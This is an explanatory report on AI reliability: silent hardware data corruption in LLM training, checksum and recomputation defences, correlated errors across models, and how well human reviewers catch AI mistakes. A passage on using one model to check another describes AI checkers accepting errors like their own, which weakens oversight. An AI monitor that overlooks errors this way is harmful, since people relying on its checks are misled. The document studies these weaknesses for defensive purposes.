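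In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had kept out of use because of silent data corruption. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time, using settings that gave identical results on any two healthy machines, so any difference came from the hardware. In a single step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. Over a longer run, the loss was almost the same on the faulty machines as on the healthy one, but the models' parameters drifted steadily apart.

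Drift does not necessarily make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also further trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, on multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On a mathematics test, the faults changed up to 42% of the model's answers, but shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 57%. But on a reading test where the healthy machine's model got 91% right, one faulty machine's model got nothing right, because the loss had jumped near the end of training. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in the same task, and their models recovered.

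Fifteen machines can't show the full range of faults, so Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 GPU. They recorded the resulting error patterns and inserted them into 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. They counted a run as unchanged if the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, ended within 1% of normal. Between 57% and 76% of runs met this standard, depending on the model and the number format. The results for the smaller model were:

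| Number format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Bfloat16 (16 bits) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs crashed most often but almost never produced a damaged model. This may be the better outcome, since developers notice a crash. Damage in the other formats was sometimes severe. When a fault was active in every step, the median FP16 run had a perplexity of 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs reached 192 or more. Faults active in at most 1% of steps made no measurable difference to perplexity.

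The loss curve did not always show the damage. In some runs the loss jumped and then recovered, while in others it looked normal throughout as the parameters drifted. Models from both groups did worse than normal on tests of language understanding. Checking for NaN values prevented many crashes but could not detect errors that left every number finite.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated faults whose effects fade from those whose effects last. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small models, then compared the largest rise in loss with the rise that remained at the end. Errors in several parts of the forward pass caused a large rise that later training mostly erased. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much each earlier word influences the next, caused only a small rise at first but the largest lasting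 one. So an alarm triggered by sudden jumps in the loss could miss the most persistent damage.

These studies reached different results on how vulnerable the forward pass is. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors there had little lasting effect, and that most of the damage came from errors in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in either pass caused serious damage. This may be because Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in a small part of the GPU, while the other two teams used larger or more varied errors.

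Altenbernd and colleagues also found that gradient clipping, a standard safeguard, can waste computation. Clipping multiplies a gradient $g$ by $\tau/\|g\|$ whenever its size $\|g\|$ exceeds a limit $\tau$. If one corrupted value makes $\|g\|$ infinite, the multiplier becomes zero, and the program discards everything learned in that step. In a large training job, that could be the work of thousands of GPUs.

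All three simulations used small models and far more frequent faults than data centres normally have, so the effects on a large model may differ. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which used real faulty hardware, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was.

### Errors while a model is answering users

During training, later steps can partly repair an error, but no such steps follow when a model is answering users. A transient error may spoil only one answer, while a corrupted parameter can affect every answer from that copy of the model until someone reloads it. Meta (2024) warns that this can make a model's output wrong or lower in quality. *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes finding the most sensitive parameters by measuring the probability that corrupting a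 given parameter leads to a wrong output.

Altenbernd and colleagues review earlier experiments on this stage, in which the effect of a flipped bit depended on the model's design, the number format and the bit's position. One of the studies found that random flips reduced the quality of language models' output more than researchers had assumed, and that larger models were no more resistant. Bugs in the software that runs a model can look like hardware faults from outside. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace such bugs by comparing a program's intermediate results with those of a trusted program.

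### Error-correcting memory and screening

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. The simplest version adds one parity bit, chosen to make the number of 1s even, so a single flip makes the number odd and reveals the error. Several parity bits that cover overlapping groups also show which bit flipped, so the memory can correct it. The usual type corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but may miss three or more. It also can't detect wrong arithmetic, so if a chip calculates that 2 × 3 is 7, the memory will store the 7 as valid data. Lei and colleagues even found a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory that its error correction had not caught.

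Screening means running calculations with known answers before a chip goes into use, and again from time to time. Zheng and colleagues found that standard test programs missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because a defect may appear only with certain operations and numbers. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, the manufacturer's tests took hours and caught two of eight faulty machines. These machines were unusually hard cases because all eight had already passed screening. Earlier work at ByteDance had put the detection rate at about 70%.

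### Repeating the calculation

Engineers can also run a calculation twice and compare the results, but doing this for every calculation would roughly double the computing required. The second run should use a different chip, because a permanent defect may produce the same wrong answer twice.

The comparison works only if fault-free chips produce identical results, and often they don't, because the order of additions affects rounding. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Zheng and colleagues fixed the order of operations throughout training, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. When something looks wrong, their system has two groups of GPUs repeat the same steps and compares the results. Training can resume within about an hour, while engineers look for the defective GPU separately.

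Repeating only part of the work takes less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a step when the parameter updates suddenly change in size. This slowed training by about 1% and brought the final loss back to normal, but it would miss corruption that causes no sudden change. Lei and colleagues compare the results of calculations that training programs already do twice to save memory. This found 12 of their 18 incidents, and their whole system slowed training by 0.86%. The system missed one faulty GPU that they know of, whose error occurred in a part of the model that the system did not check.

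Xia and colleagues recalculate the queries and keys and monitor other parts of the forward pass. They also scale the gradients so that bit flips do less harm. A gradient value of $2^{-20}$ has the exponent 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 16 from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. If the program first multiplies every gradient by $2^{15}$, the exponent becomes 122, or 01111010, and the same flip divides the value by 65,536. Shrinking one value does much less damage than inflating it. The program reverses the scaling before it updates the parameters. Together, the three measures slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another and kept the results close to normal. But the simulated faults were all transient, so recalculating always gave the right result.

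### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which has a cheaper check. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. To check these totals without the full multiplication, add up the rows of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply the first matrix by those sums:

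$$1\times11+2\times15=41\qquad\qquad 3\times11+4\times15=93$$

If a faulty chip gives 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93 and the check fails. A similar check on the columns fails for the second column, so the two checks together show which number is wrong and by how much. Two errors in the same row can cancel out, for example if 43 becomes 47 and 50 becomes 46, but the column check would still catch them.

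Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the row check takes $n^2$. In tests by Lei and colleagues, row checks combined with their other detection methods slowed training by about 1.6% on average. Adding column checks raised the slowdown to about 2.4%.

Rounding makes checksums less reliable because the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that a strict check in bfloat16 raises false alarms. A looser check misses small errors. Lei and colleagues instead add up the more precise 32-bit values that the GPU holds before rounding. With bfloat16 totals, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger for the check to detect it as reliably.

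Checksums can't detect errors in many operations other than matrix multiplication. Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect the corruption on their machines with checksums. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults causing it were outside the circuits that multiply matrices.

### Faulty sensors in vehicles and robots

A car or robot can calculate correctly and still do the wrong thing if a sensor gives it a false measurement. A sensor that stops sending data is easy to notice, but one that repeats an old reading or drifts slowly from the true value is more like silent corruption, because each reading looks plausible.

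Designers usually guard against faulty sensors by comparing several of them. If three speed sensors read 50, 50 and 80 kilometres per hour, the program can use the middle value and ignore the faulty one. With only two sensors, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which is wrong. Extra sensors of the same type help less when one cause affects them all, as when fog obscures every camera. A radar can still work in fog, but the program then has to combine two kinds of measurement that may disagree even when both sensors are working correctly.

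The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and showed how dangerous it can be to rely on one sensor. The aircraft's flight-control software, which did not use machine learning, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but the software used only one at a time.

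### Has silent corruption in an AI system hurt anyone?

None of the studies of silent corruption described above links it to an injury or a wrong decision about a person. This is only weak evidence that no such case has occurred, since the researchers studied chips and training runs, not accidents. After an accident, a corrupted output would look like any other mistake by the model, and repeating the calculation would often give the right answer. On one of Lei and colleagues' faulty GPUs, only one of 50 identical runs of a small training program went wrong. To prove the cause, an investigator would need a record of the inputs and of which chip processed them, and would have to test that chip before someone replaced it.

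Hardware probably accounts for a very small share of the false answers that chatbots give. ByteDance had one detected incident in nearly two million GPU-hours, while even the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience gave about 12 false answers per 100 questions. The comparison is rough, because one incident can corrupt many numbers and the GPUs were training models, not answering questions. A low rate of hardware faults is less reassuring in a car or a surgical robot, where a single wrong output could injure someone.

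## Why does one error reach many people at once?

An AI error can reach many people because the same model, or a similar one, makes decisions about all of them. Suppose that each of five employers has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. Suitable applicants then get 0.25 wrong rejections on average, whether or not the employers err independently. If they do, 23% of these applicants get at least one wrong rejection, but nearly all of them still have other offers, because the chance that all five employers reject the same applicant is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use one model that makes the same mistake every time, 5% of suitable applicants are rejected by all five employers and the rest by none.

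Mistakes that several systems make on the same cases are called correlated errors. They can arise even when the systems look unrelated.

### What AI systems have in common

Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. By February 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the international safety report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). If one user in 100,000 got a harmful answer each week, that would be 7,000 people.

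Developers also train different models on much of the same public text, and train some models on the outputs of others. Companies that buy from different suppliers may be using the same underlying model without knowing it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had publicly stated a connection between the two models.

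Speed increases the number of victims. A caseworker who misreads a rule and decides 20 cases a day can make at most 100 wrong decisions in a working week. A program that handles 10,000 cases a day could make 100 in about 15 minutes. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic that a clerk could have done, but automation applied it to hundreds of thousands of people.

### How a more accurate system can leave everyone worse off

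Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either of them, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking.

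Suppose that three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order, then gives these average values for a firm's hire:

| The firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
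|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both use it. Both then average 1.236 instead of 1.241. The first hire improves from 1.429 to 1.472, but the second falls from 1.054 to 1.000, because the firm that chooses second has to take the next candidate from the same list, with the same mistakes. Its own evaluator might have spotted a good candidate whom the first firm had overlooked.

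Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must be worth more on average than the second person on that list. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, although they would hire better people if neither used it.

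The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other plausible models do not. In one common ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In an example with 15 candidates, the second firm did better using the first firm's ranking than using an equally accurate one of its own.

The range of accuracy in which a shared algorithm does harm can also be narrow. In the three-candidate example, both firms choose the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, and above it, both firms gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case where the loss is about 4% and another, with three firms, where it is well under 1%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related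 hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

These calculations add up the value of the people hired, so they leave out the harm to someone whom every firm rejects. Kim and colleagues studied that harm by having 20 language models rate real résumés and simulating firms that each interviewed the top-rated quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. If they all used one model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. Some of those applicants may have been rightly excluded because they were unsuitable.

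In a second simulation, each firm had exactly one job to fill, and sharing a model had advantages for applicants. Those who got offers tended to get several and could choose the job they preferred. Sharing a model also helped people who can't apply everywhere, because it reduced the benefit of sending many applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when they chose at random. The firms did worse, because a shared model was less likely than a mix of models to get them the applicants human raters had scored highest.

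### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

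Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Question difficulty probably explains little of the trend. Good models may make similar errors because they fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. However, neither team's measure accounts for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others.

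The trend has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the errors of one group of models across 62 tasks (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the correlation between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two models with the smallest errors, was only 0.12.

Models' errors can become more similar without harming more people. Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases and all other models make the same error in a quarter of those cases. Then 5% of all cases go wrong in every model. If better models are wrong in 6% of cases and share two-thirds of their errors, only 4% of all cases go wrong in every model. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert advice, assumes that models improve in this way, losing their individual errors faster than their shared ones.

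### Adding more models

Engineers often make a system safer by adding a second component in case the first fails. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this with AI agents. In one part of the experiment, two agents running the same Mistral model worked on 6,000 tasks, with the first handing its work to the second. The first agent failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. These shared failures made up 90% of the tasks on which at least one agent failed.

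The first agent's failures could have caused some of the second's, but the pattern also appeared when agents worked separately. Much of the overlap probably came from tasks that were hard for any model. When the second agent ran a different company's model, both agents still failed on 79% of the tasks that either failed. The drop from 90% to 79% is better evidence of how much sharing a model adds to the overlap. Whether two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite this experiment as a reason not to multiply the reliabilities of such agents as if they failed independently.

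Voting among models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. If $k$ models vote and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

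Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would be worth only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

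A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly by majority vote, while the best model scored 90.5% on its own. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

Voting is still useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on reading official hazard statements for chemicals. On substances with several statements, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the best in none. A vote among the three failed in 1 of 70. The vote protected users from the weakest model, but the difference between the vote and the best model could be due to chance, since the whole test covered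 only nine substances.

### Using one model to check another

Many developers have a second model check the first one's answers, but the check catches fewer errors when both models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model gets 100 answers wrong. A checker that catches 90% of those errors misses 10. If the checker makes the same mistake in 60 cases and catches 90% of the other 40, it misses 64.

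Experiments confirm that checkers are lenient towards mistakes like their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every checker accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias towards models from the same family, and found that strong reasoning models gained most from a checker from a different family. Similarity can also distort comparisons between models. Goel and colleagues describe a large Qwen model that judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

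A checker that runs the same model can still help if it does something the first copy did not. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives examples such as looking up a source for one disputed claim, repeating a calculation or comparing several attempts at the same task. These steps make the checker less likely to repeat the mistake because they give it new evidence, while rereading the answer provides little.

Developers should therefore choose a checker by testing it and the model it checks on the same cases and counting the errors that get past both. A checker that is accurate overall, or sold under a different brand, may still miss the other model's errors.

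### Are scattered human errors better?

People's mistakes tend to be more varied than AI models' mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research that Spiro cites. The human forecasters answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

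Kohli's calculation also favours people, giving human annotators the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions. But it defined the right answer as the one most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake shared by most of them would have counted as correct.

People do share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that, before ChatGPT, human forecasters were biased on much the same topics as the models (correlation 0.87). The figure covers only five broad topics, but it fits the idea that models learned their biases from people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a problem could make both people and models more likely to get it wrong.

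Suppose instead that recruiters at the five employers share a prejudice against a tenth of applicants. Each recruiter wrongly rejects 41% of those applicants and 1% of the others, so the average error rate is still 5%. The chance that all five wrongly reject a randomly chosen applicant is now $0.1\times0.41^5$, or about 1 in 860. That is thousands of times higher than with independent errors, but still far below the 5% for a single shared model.

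Human decisions are inconsistent, which causes problems too. Two people with identical applications may get different answers depending on who reads them, and retraining one recruiter does not improve the others. Once someone finds a flaw in a shared system, its owner can correct every copy, as carmakers do when they recall a fleet. The flaw can also be easier to find, because thousands of identical mistakes form a pattern.

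These advantages depend on someone noticing the pattern and acting on it. If every employer uses the same model, no other employer will hire a rejected applicant and find out that they were suitable. Customers may also be slow to install a correction, as many hospitals were with Epic's sepsis model.

### What evidence would settle the question?

Existing studies mostly test whether models make the same mistakes, which does not show how many people those mistakes harm. Spiro followed 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear shift in human forecasts towards the models' errors. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its forecasters were unusually skilled, so they may have been less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

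A better study would follow the same applicants across many employers, some of which adopt a shared system while others keep their own recruiters. It would need an independent measure of who was suitable and enough time for faults to be found and repaired. Researchers could then compare the total number of wrong rejections and the number of suitable people whom every employer rejected. Kim and colleagues note that New York City already requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that few studies have examined what happens when several firms share one.

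If a shared hiring system reduced both the number of wrong rejections and the number of people shut out by every employer, its accuracy and easier repair would outweigh its correlated errors. If it reduced wrong rejections overall but shut more people out everywhere, whether it was better would depend on how much worse it is for one person to lose five jobs than for five people to lose one each.

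## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Human reviewers catch some AI errors, but they also accept many wrong outputs and reject some right ones. They can overrule the system and are often the last safeguard before a failure does harm. How much they help depends on their working conditions as well as how careful they are.

A reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the system. A caseworker can check a fraud score against payslips, for example, but not if the score is all they see. The reviewer also needs the skill to judge that evidence, the time to look at it and the authority to change the result. The officials who heard appeals against Idaho's benefits formula felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority.

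Finally, overruling the system must not be riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. Hoffmann describes how this went wrong with NarxCare, an American tool that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform doctors' decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with chronic pain struggle to get the medicine they need.

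Even reviewers with good working conditions may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

### When does review reduce errors?

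Let $e$ be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and $w$ the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. In a yes-or-no decision, overruling a wrong output makes it right and overruling a right one makes it wrong. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)w$$

Small changes in $w$ matter a great deal, because there are usually many more right outputs than wrong ones:

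| System's error rate | Errors caught | Right outputs overruled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 1% | 2.96% |
| 4% | 50% | 3% | 4.88% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1.49% |

In the second row, review leaves more wrong decisions than the system would have made alone. Review reduces errors only if $w$ is below $ec/(1-e)$, which is about 2.1% in the first two rows and 0.5% in the third. A reviewer who reduces errors in a weak system can therefore increase them in a better one.

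The formula counts all errors as equally harmful, but often they are not. If an uncorrected AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly overruled output, the reviewer in the second row reduces the total harm per 100 cases from 40 units to about 23.

In practice, reviewers can often overrule AI suggestions that are correct. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners diagnosing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, the examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. They reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion in only about 5%. Based on the published shares, the AI alone would have been right in about 85% of cases, while the examiners using it were right in about 74%. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis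 even though the AI agreed with it.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, it used Hedges' $g$, the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of results. People with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g=-0.23$). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most human review works.

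People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI ($g=0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g=-0.54$).

In one research team's experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. If people and the AI made errors independently, at least one of the two would have been right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. The bird group came close to that limit, but the hotel group often failed to choose the right answer when one was available. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

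In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g=0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g=-0.35$). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

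The update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Neither analysis can show that explanations caused a difference, because the experiments with and without them also differed in other ways. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

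### What happens when doctors get wrong advice?

These averages combine good and bad advice. To measure how well people catch errors, researchers have to give them advice known to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

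The study shows that specialists can give up a judgement they are able to make correctly. However, an error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and the researchers deliberately earned the radiologists' trust first. A doctor who used a system with that error rate for months might learn to doubt it.

Doctors also follow wrong AI advice when they are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

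The doctors whose AI recommendations included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the flawed cases averaged about 28 points. Because the comparison group had correct advice, the gap reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of useful help. Separating the two would have required a third group without AI.

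Experience can protect reviewers better than the mammogram study suggests. An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, summarised in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, tested nearly 800 people with a skin-condition AI tool that explained its reasoning. Primary care doctors' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did, and laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%.

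Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is right. If people gain $G$ when the AI is right and lose $L$ when it is wrong, they benefit on average once the AI's accuracy exceeds $L/(G+L)$. The table applies this to the laypeople in the skin study and to *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting medical X-rays:

| Who used the AI | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When it was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
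|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, X-rays | +13.4 | −4.8 | 26% |
| Students, X-rays | +13.0 | −9.6 | 42% |
| Laypeople, skin conditions | about +13 | about −21 | 62% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes that people would trust a worse AI just as much. It still shows why a tool can raise average accuracy even though its users are bad at catching its errors. But the patients whose cases the AI gets wrong are worse off than they would have been without it.

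In the skin study, people, even doctors, also deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. A clinic could require doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the system's. They would then have an independent opinion to compare with the output, but the system would save less time, which is often the reason for buying it.

Another approach is to warn reviewers about doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4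 to 13.9). The method may work less well in ordinary use, because errors that researchers plant can be easy for other models to spot, whereas other models share many of a model's natural errors.

### Can reviewers stop biased recommendations?

A biased hiring recommendation can be harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because the recruiter who accepts it may still have made a defensible choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people online to pick three of five job candidates within four minutes. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Since participants had to choose three, they normally picked a majority from one group.

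Participants favoured White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When a simulated AI recommended only candidates from one group, participants favoured that group 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the job and the direction of the bias. When the bias was milder, at levels based on tests of real models, their choices closely matched the AI's. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

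The participants were not recruiters, and they lost nothing by following the AI because the candidates were equally qualified. Professionals who have something to lose might behave differently. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of real applicants and was paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done in a task, such as adding up numbers or repaying money.

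Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the group using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its advice as readily as the others followed the fair AI's. The professionals had tended to favour women without AI, but favoured men when advised by the generic AI.

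Yet these professionals did not follow the AI closely. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Reviewers can reject a large share of a system's advice and still let its bias affect their decisions, because whether they reject advice depends little on whether it is flawed.

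The two experiments had different results on how much people defer to AI, but in both, a biased system changed who got chosen. In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals in the European study said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Without that feedback, reviewers can't tell whether to trust the system more or less.

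### Why did AI help in Swedish breast screening?

Radiologists did better with AI in a large trial under real conditions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

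Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The false alarm rate was the same in both groups, with 98.5% of women without cancer getting the all-clear. The radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

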